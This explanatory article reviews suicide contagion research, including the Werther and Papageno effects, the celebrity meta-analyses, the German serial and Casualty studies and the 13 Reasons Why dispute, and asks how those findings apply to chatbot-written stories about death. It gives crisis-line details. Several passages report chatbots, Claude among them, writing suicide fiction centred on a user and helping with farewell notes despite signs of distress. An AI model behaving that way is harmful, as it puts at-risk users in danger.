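# Suicide contagion research and AI-generated creative writing about death

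## What do suicide contagion and AI creative writing about death mean?

Suicide contagion is a rise in suicidal behaviour caused by exposure to someone else's suicide, real or portrayed. For about fifty years, researchers have looked for it mainly by counting deaths in the weeks after a newspaper reports a suicide to a large audience, perhaps a million readers. Now a person can also ask a chatbot for a story whose main character dies by suicide, and a language model, the program behind the chatbot, writes it within seconds for that person alone. Researchers don't yet know how far the findings about newspaper reports apply to these stories. The question is pressing because people already request such stories and AI companies have to decide how their models respond.

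Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, or chat with a counsellor on its website. The service is free and open day and night. People in other countries can start with a national crisis line or the local emergency number.

### Contagion

Researchers borrowed the word contagion from medicine and have never fully agreed on its meaning for suicide. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed the definitions in 340 publications. Of these, 20.3% used the word for a cluster, meaning several suicides close together in time or place, 68.5% used it for whatever mechanism produces clusters, and 11.2% gave no clear definition. The cluster sense causes the most trouble because it makes the argument circular, with every cluster counting as proof of contagion. Several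 suicides in one institution may share a cause, such as bad management, without anyone having copied anyone else.

Writers who had a mechanism in mind usually meant imitation. Others supposed that something passes from person to person like a germ, that vulnerable people seek each other out, or that shared surroundings put everyone at risk together. Cheng and colleagues prefer imitation because researchers can test it on both individuals and whole populations. They trace one version to Wheeler, a psychologist of the 1960s, who defined contagion more strictly than people do in everyday use. In his definition, a person is already inclined to do something but is held back by inner restraints, and seeing somebody else do it without punishment weakens those restraints.

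If contagion means a rise in suicides caused by exposure, a cluster alone cannot establish it. Researchers also have to show that the exposure came first and that the deaths would not have happened without it.

### The Werther effect and the Papageno effect

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media report or portray a suicide. The American sociologist David Phillips, who coined the term, found in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974) that between 1947 and 1968, suicides in Britain and the United States increased just after newspapers publicised a suicide. Usage has since broadened. In *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018), an Australian government-funded review, Pirkis, Blood and colleagues also apply the term to suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts.

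Phillips took the name from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero loves a woman who has promised to marry another man, and dies by suicide. The book was a sensation across Europe. Young men dressed like Werther, and according to the usual story, a wave of readers died as he had. Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the novel, and a parish priest in Milan tried to protect his parishioners by buying every copy he could get. Japan had already banned a group of Kabuki plays about lovers' suicides in 1723 because of a similar accusation.

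The evidence for that wave is thin. Phillips conceded, in the article that introduced the name, that nobody had conclusively demonstrated widespread imitation of Werther. In *Självmordsepidemi efter ”den unge Werther”?*, Thorson (1998) searched library collections in Stockholm, found a handful of reported cases, and concluded that the feared epidemic seems never to have occurred. In a later English-language article, Thorson and Öberg (2003) similarly found a few imitative suicides but no convincing evidence of an epidemic.

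A later search found more cases but did not change the picture much. Mestas (2023), in *The ‘Werther Effect’ of Goethe’s Werther*, searched the digitised newspapers of Germany, Austria and Switzerland from 1774 onwards. Out of 7,473 search results, only 12 articles described particular deaths that the press connected with the novel. Eight of the cases, scattered between 1780 and 1903, were new to the scholarly literature. The press usually made the connection because the book lay beside the person who had died or was mentioned in a note they left. Many more articles simply asserted that there had been an epidemic, often while denouncing immoral reading. One observer in Leipzig wrote in 1783 that everybody had expected young people to die in every city every year, but that none had.

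There are no reliable suicide figures for the eighteenth century, so nobody can check whether the rate rose, and one newspaper said in 1777 that it would leave out further cases it knew of to spare the families. Mestas thinks Goethe's novel probably did prompt some imitation but leaves open whether the cases amount to an epidemic. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an epidemic. Thorson cites a Stockholm medical officer's maxim that three cases are enough, and the cases linked to Goethe's novel would meet that standard. In *A Possible Suicide Epidemic After Weininger's "Sex and Character"*, Lester replied to Thorson and Öberg that Weininger's 1903 book might be a better example, though Lester too says only that it may have led to deaths.

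Researchers still report the wave. In *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021), a review of 108 papers, Domaradzki states as fact that numerous suicides followed the novel. Pirkis and colleagues mention a rise in several European countries and cite Thorson and Öberg, who had doubted it. This is a flaw in the historical account but doesn't affect the findings of modern studies, which use death records and don't depend on what happened after Goethe's novel. An older objection does apply to those studies. In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion, but thought imitation too rare to show up in a nation's suicide rate.

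The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or behaviour after exposure to a story of someone coping with a suicidal crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named it in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010) after Papageno, a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved Papagena. Three boys point out other things he could do, and he lives. The 2010 article used the name for any protective effect of media reporting. Later writers tend to reserve it for stories of coping and recovery, as Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal do when discussing social media in *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026).

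### What researchers count, and how

Both effects can concern suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths, and it matters which of these a researcher has measured. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. An attempt is an act, and researchers need a rule to separate the two. When Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues sorted newspaper articles, they counted an act that another person stopped at the last moment as an attempt, and an act that the person called off at the last moment as ideation. Self-injury without any intent to die is a separate category.

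*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for AI companies and clinicians, describes a range that begins with self-harm to relieve emotional pain, without suicidal thoughts. It continues through passive ideation (wishing to be dead without meaning to act), active thoughts, planning and preparation, and ends with an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, and most never attempt suicide. Domaradzki reports more than twenty attempts for every death. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

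So a change in one outcome is weak evidence about another. A text that gives its readers darker thoughts for an hour may never lead to a death. Deaths are so rare that any study small enough for the researchers to interview every participant could easily miss a real increase in them.

This is why so much of the evidence comes from ecological studies, which compare whole populations or periods without knowing which individuals were exposed. Such studies make up more than half of the 163 studies of news and information media that Pirkis and colleagues collected. For example, in the study that gave the Papageno effect its name, researchers took newspaper articles from the first half of 2005 and worked out where in Austria each newspaper had most of its readers. They then compared the suicide rate there in the week starting on the day of publication with the rate in the week starting two weeks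 earlier. They skipped the week in between, in case the story had already appeared on television or the internet.

A study of this kind can show that deaths in a population rose or fell after coverage of suicide, but not that the people who died had seen any of it. Timing can also be a weakness. Most of the television studies in the review by Pirkis and colleagues used monthly figures, so some of the deaths they counted may have come before the broadcast.

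Two other designs follow individuals. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once, which can show whether those who saw a story changed more afterwards than those who did not. But people choose what they read and watch, and those who seek out stories about suicide may already have been at greater risk. In a randomised trial, researchers assign texts by chance, so they can show that the text caused a difference between the groups. They measure thoughts, mood and attitudes rather than deaths, because trials are far too small to count deaths and no ethics board would approve one designed to cause them.

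Many ecological studies report a rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after exposure divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.13 means the rate is 13% higher. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of suicides after media reports of a celebrity's suicide and estimated a ratio of 1.13. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.08 to 1.18. For reports of suicide in general, the ratio was 1.002, with an interval of 0.997 to 1.008. That interval contains 1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

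A ratio means little without a baseline. If ten people in a population of a million would ordinarily die by suicide in a month, a ratio of 1.13 raises that to 11.3, a little over one more death. Across a large country, that adds up to many lives. But the calculation can't identify which of the million were at risk or how the report affected any one of them, so it can't be used to predict how a story would affect the particular person asking a chatbot for it.

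### Five kinds of text

The other half of the comparison needs sorting as well, since people who ask a language model to write about death want very different things. The requests differ in their subject and in who will read the result, and they fall into five kinds:

1. Fiction for other readers, as when a novelist wants help with a chapter in which a character dies by suicide.
2. Poems and stories of grief or mortality in which suicide plays no part, such as an elegy for a grandmother.
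3. Fiction about the user's own death, with the user as a character under their own name or a thin disguise.
4. Role-play, in which the user and the model each speak as a character and make up the story between them, turn by turn.
5. Farewell letters to the people someone is leaving behind.

AI-assisted fiction written for other readers is closest to what researchers have already studied, because it reaches an audience the way any other fiction does. The model is a kind of co-writer, and the person using it may be in no danger.

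Most poems and stories about death and grief do not concern suicide, and contagion research offers very little evidence about them. Pirkis and colleagues and Domaradzki both searched databases for studies of suicide, so they would not have found a study of how elegies affect mourners. The Austrian researchers started with 1,055 newspaper articles that contained the word suicide or a German synonym. They dropped those that used it as a metaphor or mentioned it in passing, along with a large number about suicide bombing, and kept 497. Findings from such a sample give no grounds for treating a request for a funeral poem as dangerous, or for assuming that the poem will help.

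Fiction about the user's own death has no real counterpart in the news, which covers strangers or, at most, celebrities the reader admires. Axios (2026) reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that a friend of Sarah Schwettmann shared suicide fiction that Claude, Anthropic's model, had been writing for them. Schwettmann is chief scientist of Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. The story centred on its reader, gave the reader's friends supporting parts, and included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

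Role-play also differs from the media studied in older research because there is no finished text for anyone to be exposed to. The user writes half of it and can steer the rest. Pirkis and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with the internet. They had to widen their review to include people who search, converse and publish for themselves, because the usual model of media influence treats people as consumers of published material. Role-play can also be about the user's own death. Jordan News reports in *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* that models often went along with such requests in tests by Transluce. The tests used language models to simulate users so that nobody at risk had to take part.

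Requests for farewell letters are the hardest to classify. Someone with a terminal illness may want help with a letter to their children, a screenwriter may need one for a scene, and someone else may be planning to die that night. Transluce found most models too willing to help with farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Companies including OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations about suicide with chatbots.

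The wording of a request often fits more than one of these kinds. A story about a man who writes to his family before he dies could be a chapter for a novel, a disguised account of the user's own plans, or a way to get the letter itself written. To find out which, a clinician would ask about the person's history, since earlier attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of later risk. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history.

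## Do news reports of suicide lead to more suicides?

To test whether newspaper stories about suicide led to more suicides, Phillips needed a list of widely read stories and an estimate of how many people would have died by suicide anyway. He used the 35 suicide stories that ran on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. For each story, he estimated the expected number of suicides that month by averaging the national totals for the same month a year earlier and a year later.

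In November 1965, for example, the newspaper reported the suicide of a Ku Klux Klan leader. That month 1,710 people in the United States died by suicide, 58 more than the 1,652 Phillips expected from averaging November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665). Comparing the same month in different years removes the effect of the seasons, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady rise or fall. If a story ran after the 23rd, Phillips looked at the following month instead, assuming that imitation lasts about two weeks.

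Two pairs of stories appeared close together, which left 33 cases. Suicides rose above the expected number in 26 of them and fell below it in seven. If the stories had made no difference, 26 or more rises would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. Over the month of each story and the month after it, Phillips counted 2,034 more suicides than expected, or about 58 per story. The increase was uneven, with about a quarter of it following the deaths of the film star Marilyn Monroe in 1962 and of Stephen Ward, an osteopath caught up in a British political scandal, in 1963.

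Phillips also compared countries. Sixteen of the later cases made the front page in New York but not in the *Daily Mirror*, then Britain's most popular paper. After those cases, suicides in England and Wales averaged 2.72% below the expected number. After the two that did make the *Mirror*'s front page, suicides were 13.54% above the expected number. This is what one would expect if the newspapers were responsible, but the evidence for an increase comes from only two stories, again those of Monroe and Ward.

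Later researchers could not always reproduce results of this kind. The psychologist Hittner reanalysed the data from two classic articles, allowing for the tendency of months with high expected numbers of suicides to have high observed numbers too, and found only partial support for the Werther effect. There was a similar dispute over television. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (Phillips and Carstensen, 1986) examined 38 nationally televised stories from 1973 to 1979 and counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the days just after them, against 1,555 expected. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* (Kessler, Downey and Milavsky, 1988) extended the data to 1984 and the association disappeared, because from 1981 teenage suicides fell after such newscasts. *Network television news stories about suicide*, which covered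 every network story over the same twelve years, found no reliable association among adults. It also reported that more comprehensive studies tended to find smaller effects, a pattern also seen in research from Asia.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

By 2020 more than 150 studies had examined media reports and suicide, and their results conflicted. Of the 108 papers in Domaradzki's review, 69 reported harm and 16 reported no effect, while an earlier review of 55 studies found an apparent Werther effect in only 36%. Such counts settle little, and *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* used the better method of pooling effect sizes.

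The review included only studies that compared suicides before and after media reports of real suicides, counted deaths in the whole population, and followed them for no more than two months. It excluded fiction, studies of a single age group or sex, data from before the end of the Second World War, and reports about newly emerging methods. When several studies covered the same deaths in the same place, it included only one. Of 8,823 search results, 31 studies qualified. None was rated at low risk of bias. The main analyses used the 20 studies at moderate risk, and the 11 at serious risk were used only as a check.

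| Type of report | Studies | What they measured | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's suicide | 14 | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| Celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | 11 | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Any report about suicide | 5 | All suicides, per additional article | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

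The first and last rows of the fourth column can't be compared directly. The first row compares a month or so after a celebrity's death with the time before it, while the last gives the change for each additional article, usually on the following day. Ten additional articles at 1.002 each would come to an increase of about 2%. The five studies also combined all kinds of articles about suicide, including stories of recovery that might lower the risk, and most came from the same part of the world. They show no clear effect for ordinary reports, but they don't rule one out.

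The 30% figure applies only to deaths by one method, which are a fraction of all suicides, so it can't be added to the 13%.

The 13% is an average over very different events. An estimated 83.5% of the variation between studies was real rather than due to chance (a statistic called I²). The variation was partly due to who had died, with a ratio of 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians whom most people would not have recognised.

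### What 13% means in deaths

In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) used the trend up to July 2014 to forecast a baseline of 16,849 suicides in the United States for the last five months of that year. That is about 3,370 a month, or 10.5 per million people per month in a population of roughly 320 million.

A 13% rise would add about 438 deaths in the month, and the confidence interval of 8% to 18% corresponds to between about 270 and 607 deaths. A health department would have to take that increase seriously, even though the added risk for a resident picked at random is about one in 730,000, which most people would ignore in their own lives.

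Some residents are more at risk than others. One national survey estimated that 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. If all the extra deaths were among them, the added risk for each would be about one in 21,000, which is still small but more than thirty times the average across all residents.

An older meta-analysis of ten studies found 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after a celebrity's suicide. Domaradzki mistakenly reports this as 2.6 per 100,000, ten times the actual figure. At that rate, suicides in the United States would more than triple for a month, which has never happened.

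### The death of Robin Williams

The actor and comedian Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014, and news organisations around the world covered his death heavily. Researchers in several countries then studied its effect using nearly the same method, so comparing their results shows how much the effect varies by country.

In the United States, Fink and colleagues counted 18,690 suicides from August to December, 1,841 (about 11%) more than forecast. The article gives 9.85%, which is the excess as a share of the deaths observed. To check the model, Fink and colleagues ran it on the last five months of 2013, when there had been no such event, and it predicted the deaths well. Researchers in Canada and Australia found rises of about 10%.

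Suicides did not clearly rise in England and Wales. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, expected 1,949 suicides over the same five months and counted 2,051, which was within the normal range. They offer several explanations, all of which they describe as speculative. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where one of his biggest films earned $0.55 per head of population, compared with $0.84 in North America. British reporting may have been more restrained, though British journalists were criticising one another's coverage at the time and nobody had analysed its content. Crisis services may have reached more of the middle-aged men thought to be most at risk.

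Random variation is at least as good an explanation. The count was still 5% above the forecast, and smaller populations give noisier figures. The American forecast for August had a margin of about 5% either way, while a typical monthly forecast for England and Wales had a margin of about 10%, so ordinary variation could easily have hidden a rise of the American size in any one month. The British result therefore doesn't rule out an effect, and it is compatible with one half as large as the American one.

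In the United States, suicides stayed high throughout 2015, long after the coverage had faded. Either the effect lasted far longer than the few weeks most researchers assume, or something else also raised the rate. In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the stages with a model adapted from infectious disease. People in the model move from not thinking about suicide to thinking about it, and some of them then die by suicide. The researchers fitted the model to death records and calls to the national crisis line. They estimated that the rates at which suicidal thoughts and deaths spread jumped after Williams's death and returned to normal within two weeks, but that the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed above normal for longer. The model is useful for showing how a brief event could have an effect that outlasts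 it, but it isn't independent evidence of contagion, since the researchers assumed that contagion accounts for 10% of suicides. Calls to a crisis line may also rise simply because news reports print the number.

### South Korea

South Korea has one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and several well-known entertainers there died by suicide in the 2000s. Researchers have studied these deaths closely, and their results depended heavily on how they chose which deaths to study.

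Fu and Chan (2013), in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, suspected that earlier researchers had picked celebrities whose deaths already seemed to have had an impact. To avoid this, they searched the archives of two broadcasters and three newspapers and included every entertainer's suicide they found, 13 in total between 2005 and 2009. Three happened in the same week and were counted as one, which left 11 incidents to test.

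Suicides rose significantly after three of the 11 incidents. The largest rise came after the week in which three entertainers died, with about 149 additional deaths in a week, a large increase on the average of about 235 a week over the whole period. For the other eight incidents, four estimates were above zero and four below, and together they nearly cancel out. If every celebrity's death had a moderate effect that was hard to detect, most of those eight estimates should have been above zero.

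Fu and Chan suggest that several of these deaths received little coverage, and that one involved a scandal which may have kept the public from identifying with the person. They also suggest that a big rise in suicides may bring forward deaths that would otherwise have come later, leaving fewer to follow the next report. Any of these explanations could be right, but two of the incidents without a significant rise had more than 2,000 news stories each, so the amount of coverage alone can't explain the results.

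*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found a larger effect in daily figures from South Korea, where an average of 37 people a day died by suicide between 2005 and 2018. In the ten days after a celebrity's suicide, the number was 19% higher, or about seven additional deaths a day. The rise was 34% among people aged 10 to 29, and there was little sign of one among people over 50. However, Ha and Yang included only celebrities whose deaths had produced more than 300 online news articles, so they measured what follows a heavily reported death, while Fu and Chan measured what follows an entertainer's death in general. The two results fit together reasonably well if the effect is large after a few deaths and small or absent after the rest. A Japanese study by Ueda and colleagues is also consistent with this. According to Domaradzki, it followed 109 deaths of well-known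 people over two decades and found an immediate rise of 4.7%.

### Is the reporting the cause?

Suicides might rise after a celebrity's death because people are grieving, regardless of news coverage. Phillips tested this objection in 1974 by looking at the deaths of American presidents. The country mourns a president more than a councillor or a stockbroker, so if grief were the cause, suicides should rise after a president dies. Monthly figures were available for eight presidents who died in office or afterwards. Suicides rose after five of the deaths and fell after three, which is consistent with chance. However, eight cases is a small sample, and only one of the presidents died in office after 1950.

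Ha and Yang ran a better version of the test, applying the same model to ten South Korean celebrities who had died of illness or in accidents. In the ten days after those deaths, suicides were 3% lower than usual, a difference well within chance. Some of these celebrities had received more coverage than most of those who died by suicide, so grief alone looks like a poor explanation. It is harder to separate the effect of the death from the effect of the reporting, because almost everyone who learns of a celebrity's suicide does so through the media, and social media now spread the news whatever journalists do. Phillips's comparison of American and British front pages is one of the few attempts, and it depends on two stories.

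Seasons and long-term trends are easier to account for. Suicides peak in spring and summer, and in the United States they rose by roughly half between 2003 and 2020, so a comparison that ignores these patterns could find an effect after almost any event. Phillips's averaging corrected for them only crudely. Fink and colleagues show that for August 2014 it would have predicted 3,746 deaths instead of 3,586, because the average would have included the high figures from 2015. This would have hidden more than a third of the rise. Modern studies forecast from earlier years alone, and many also control for unemployment or the weather.

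Timing helps as well. With daily figures, Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, found that American suicides rose after television stories and not before them, which is hard to explain if a wave of suicides was already under way and the story merely reported part of it. Ha and Yang likewise found no rise in the ten days before a celebrity's death. They then pretended that each death had happened 30, 60 or 90 days later than it did, and found no significant effect. (This sits a little awkwardly with another of their results, a rise that still averaged 14% over 40 days.)

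Durkheim thought that suggestion could at most hasten suicides that would have happened anyway. If so, suicides should dip after each rise. Phillips found no dip in the following months, but conceded that some of these people might otherwise have died by suicide a year or more later. His data could not rule that out, and monthly counts probably never can.

Publication bias is a more serious problem. Researchers who find no effect after a celebrity's death may not write it up, and journals may not publish it if they do. The meta-analysis checked for this by plotting each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the less precise studies should scatter evenly around the average, but few results fell between no effect and the average, and a formal test confirmed the imbalance. The researchers acknowledge that the true effect may be smaller than 13%, but they point out that the ratio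 stayed at 1.10 when they added the weaker studies. Those studies had also been published, so adding them doesn't show what unpublished studies found. The ratio was also 1.10 when the researchers kept only one of three studies of Williams's death. The studies of deaths by the same method did not show the imbalance, so publication bias is less of a concern for the 30% figure.

Fu and Chan's result suggests that some of the bias arises earlier, when researchers choose which deaths to study, and a plot of published results can't fully correct for that.

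Ecological studies can't show who read the coverage. Pirkis and colleagues include specificity among their tests for a causal link, meaning that most of the people who died should have seen the coverage. Fu and Chan address this by citing other researchers' interviews with people who had attempted suicide after one of the 13 Korean deaths. Of these, 89.2% had seen the reports, and a quarter of those who had seen them said the news had influenced them. Without a comparison group, the first figure may show only that nearly everyone in the country had heard the news. The second is stronger evidence, but people in distress can't always say why they acted. That death was also one of the eight that were not followed by a significant rise in suicides.

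Reports of some celebrities' suicides probably lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened at that time, given the timing, the comparison with other celebrity deaths and the similar results from several countries. The average of 13% is probably somewhat too high, and it is a poor predictor of what will follow any particular report.

### Social learning and normalisation

News reports might lead to more suicides in two ways. The first is social learning, in which people pick up behaviour by watching others. Someone in a crisis reads about a person with similar troubles and comes to see suicide as a response to those troubles. The effect should be stronger when the reader resembles or admires the person who died. The second is normalisation, in which heavy coverage gradually makes suicide seem a common and acceptable way of dealing with difficulty, whoever the reports are about.

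If social learning is the main mechanism, the effect should depend heavily on who has died, and much of the evidence suggests that it does. Suicides rise more after the deaths of entertainers than after those of other celebrities. In Fu and Chan's data, the rises were concentrated among people of the same sex and a similar age as the entertainer. Ha and Yang found that women in particular responded far more to the deaths of female celebrities than of male ones, which is hard to explain by normalisation, since men and women were exposed to the same coverage. *Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide*, another South Korean study, compared three male actors and found the largest rise after the death of the one who was still appearing on screen when he died. The other two had largely dropped out of public view.

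In the same study, a businessman's death preceded a rise in suicides as large as those after other celebrities' deaths, although the researchers had expected it to have less influence. His death had received a great many news articles, so perhaps heavy coverage can make up for a lack of identification with the person who died.

The ratio of 1.002 for ordinary reports is only weak evidence against normalisation, because attitudes change slowly and those studies mostly looked at the next day. Gundlach and Stack's *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide* offers a much better test. It examines New York in 1913 and 1914, when the press gave extraordinary coverage to the suicides of ordinary people. They estimate that this coverage led to 89 additional deaths in the city, with an effect that appeared only once coverage had passed a threshold. Fame can't explain the rise, and normalisation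 would predict roughly this kind of threshold. But the people in the reports were also very similar to those reading about them, so social learning may account for some of the deaths too.

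## Does fiction about suicide have the same effect?

Fiction involves no real death, so researchers don't have to separate the effect of a death from the effect of the reporting. If suicides rise after a television drama, the drama itself is an obvious possible cause. Broadcasters also schedule dramas well in advance, so a wave of suicides already under way can't have prompted the broadcast. Even so, only 20 of the 108 papers in Domaradzki's review dealt with fiction.

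### A German serial shown twice

In 1981 the West German broadcaster ZDF showed a six-episode weekly serial about a 19-year-old student who dies by suicide in the first episode. The other five episodes explore why. ZDF repeated the serial in 1982, which gave Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, the best natural experiment in this field. They call the design ABABA, where A is a period without the serial and B a period with it.

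A rise in suicides after a single broadcast could have many causes, such as school exams or bad economic news. A rise after both broadcasts is much less likely to be a coincidence, because something else would have had to raise suicides both times, in the same groups of people, and stop in between. Schmidtke and Häfner also controlled for seasonal variation by comparing the weeks around each broadcast with the same weeks in other years between 1976 and 1984.

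Schmidtke and Häfner counted suicides by the method shown in the serial. Among males aged 15 to 19, the group most like the student, these rose by up to 175%. The effect weakened steadily with age and disappeared among men over 40 and women over 30. It lasted longest in the groups closest to the student's age, in some cases for 70 days after the first episode. Among males under 30, the increases after the two broadcasts closely matched the relative sizes of the two audiences.

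It is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern twice. The 175% figure needs more caution because it is the highest of several estimates and covers a narrow age group, in which a few deaths can make a large percentage difference. Deaths by one method can also rise because people switch from other methods, but that is probably not the whole explanation here, since Domaradzki reports that suicides overall increased too.

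American researchers studied television films in the same decade, with conflicting results. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (Gould and Shaffer, 1986) looked at teenagers in the New York area before and after four films. Suicide attempts averaged 22 in the two weeks after a film, compared with 14 in the two weeks before, and suicides exceeded the predicted number after three of the four films. *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Berman, 1988) used national figures for three films, two of which were also in the earlier study. It found no increase in suicides, though there was some sign that viewers had copied the method in one film. If the films in both studies had a large effect on teenagers everywhere, it should have been easier to find in a whole country than in one city.

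### A hospital drama

Most of these researchers worked from old records and couldn't ask anyone what they had watched. In 1996 a British team could plan ahead, because they learned before the broadcast that an episode of *Casualty*, a popular BBC hospital drama, would include a man in his thirties who had seriously harmed himself. Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (*British Medical Journal*, 1999) recruited 49 hospitals to count patients who had harmed themselves by the same general method in the three weeks before the episode and the three weeks after it. At 25 hospitals, staff also used a questionnaire to ask patients, among other things, whether they had seen the programme.

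The hospitals counted 2,127 patients before the episode and 2,276 after it. The number was 17% above the earlier level in the first week (95% interval 7% to 28%), 9% above it in the second (0 to 19%), and back to normal in the third. The number who had used exactly the method in the episode roughly doubled among patients who watched *Casualty* and changed little among those who didn't. This is good evidence that the episode influenced which method some people used, but weaker evidence that it influenced whether they harmed themselves.

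The questionnaires suggest the second influence was modest. In the week after the episode, staff interviewed 32 patients who had seen it, and 20% of them, about six people, said it had affected their decision to harm themselves. Before the episode, 16% of patients had watched the previous week's programme. If viewers of the episode had accounted for the whole 17% increase, their share would have risen to about 28%. It rose to 18%, which was below the 22% of the general public who had watched. Part of the increase may well have had nothing to do with the programme, but this evidence can't settle the matter. Some people may have heard about the story without seeing it, staff completed questionnaires for only about half the patients, and the figures cover only six weeks of a single autumn.

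Deaths by the method did not increase. There were 34 in the three weeks before the episode, including accidents and deaths of unclear intent, and 26 in a three-week period after it. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, so the study provides evidence about self-harm but little about suicide.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a 17-year-old girl who has died by suicide and left recordings for the people she blames. Suicide prevention organisations immediately objected to the explicit death scene, which Netflix later removed, and to the suggestion that asking for help is useless. In 2019 two research teams published analyses of American death records, and both found that more young people than expected had died by suicide after the release.

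*Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) examined monthly figures from 2013 to 2017. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than the trend and season would predict (95% interval 9% to 53%). Older age groups showed no significant change. The researchers also checked homicides, because a general worsening in young people's lives might have raised both rates, and found no significant change. The increase in suicides was clear only among boys, although the researchers had expected girls to be more affected.

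Bridge and colleagues also used a second method, forecasting suicides after the release from the numbers in the months before it. They estimated 195 additional deaths from April to December, with an interval of 168 to 222. That interval is too narrow because about 1,346 young people in the age group died by suicide in those nine months, and a count of that size varies by about 70 in either direction by chance, even if the forecast is perfect.

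Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used data from a longer period, starting in 1999, and a slightly wider age group, 10 to 19. They had no viewing figures from Netflix, so they used Twitter and Instagram posts to judge when people were watching. Most users who posted about the show first did so in April, and interest had faded by the end of June. From April to June, there were an estimated 94 additional suicides in this age group, a rise of 13.3% (5.5% to 21.1%). The rise was 12.4% among males and 21.7% among females, and there was no significant increase among people aged 20 or over.

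Both teams found an increase among the young and none among older people, but their results for girls differed. The increase in the second study was also mainly in a method different from the one in the series. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues point out that deaths by the method shown are so rare in this age group that they couldn't analyse them. They suggest that imitation of the method might have appeared among suicide attempts instead. This is plausible, but the study still lacks the match of method that made the German results so persuasive.

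Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that a series about a girl would mainly affect boys. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) removed the long-term trend and the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other from the same monthly figures, then tested what was left. Boys' suicides were still unusually high in April, but they had been just as high in March, before the series came out, and they were not significantly raised over the three months after its release combined. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April and not in March, as one would expect if the series had affected them, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

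Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the trend. Suicides among young Americans had been increasing for years, so researchers have to estimate how many would have happened in 2017 without the series. Suppose the numbers in four successive years are 100, 101, 104 and 109. A straight line fitted to them predicts 111 for the fifth year, while a curve that allows for the accelerating growth predicts 116. If 116 people then die, a researcher using the line would count five additional deaths, and one using the curve would count none. Bridge and colleagues' first model assumed steady growth of about 6% a year. Romer allowed the boys' trend to curve upwards, and pointed out that suicides among males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017.

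Romer's choice could instead understate the effect. Romer fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so if the series did raise suicides for the rest of the year, part of that effect would have bent the curve upwards and been removed as trend. The 20% rise has the same problem, since most of 2017 came after the release. A forecast based only on the months before the release avoids this, but it will be too low if the increase in suicides was already speeding up.

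Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, who ran the original study, replied in *Formal Comment* (2020). They wrote that both of their methods accounted for a trend and for seasonal variation, while Romer's ignored seasonal variation, and that Romer had still reproduced their main result, the April increase among boys. They suggested that the trailers Netflix showed throughout March might explain that month's rise. They also argued that boys had someone to identify with, because a male character in the series also attempts suicide.

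Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that a trailer would have to be as harmful as the whole series to explain the increase in March. Google searches about suicide did not noticeably increase until after the release. Bridge and colleagues' forecasting method also assumed a linear trend, so it would miss an accelerating increase. Romer saw no sign of a seasonal pattern in the adjusted figures and argued that ignoring one, if it existed, would only make a spring increase easier to find.

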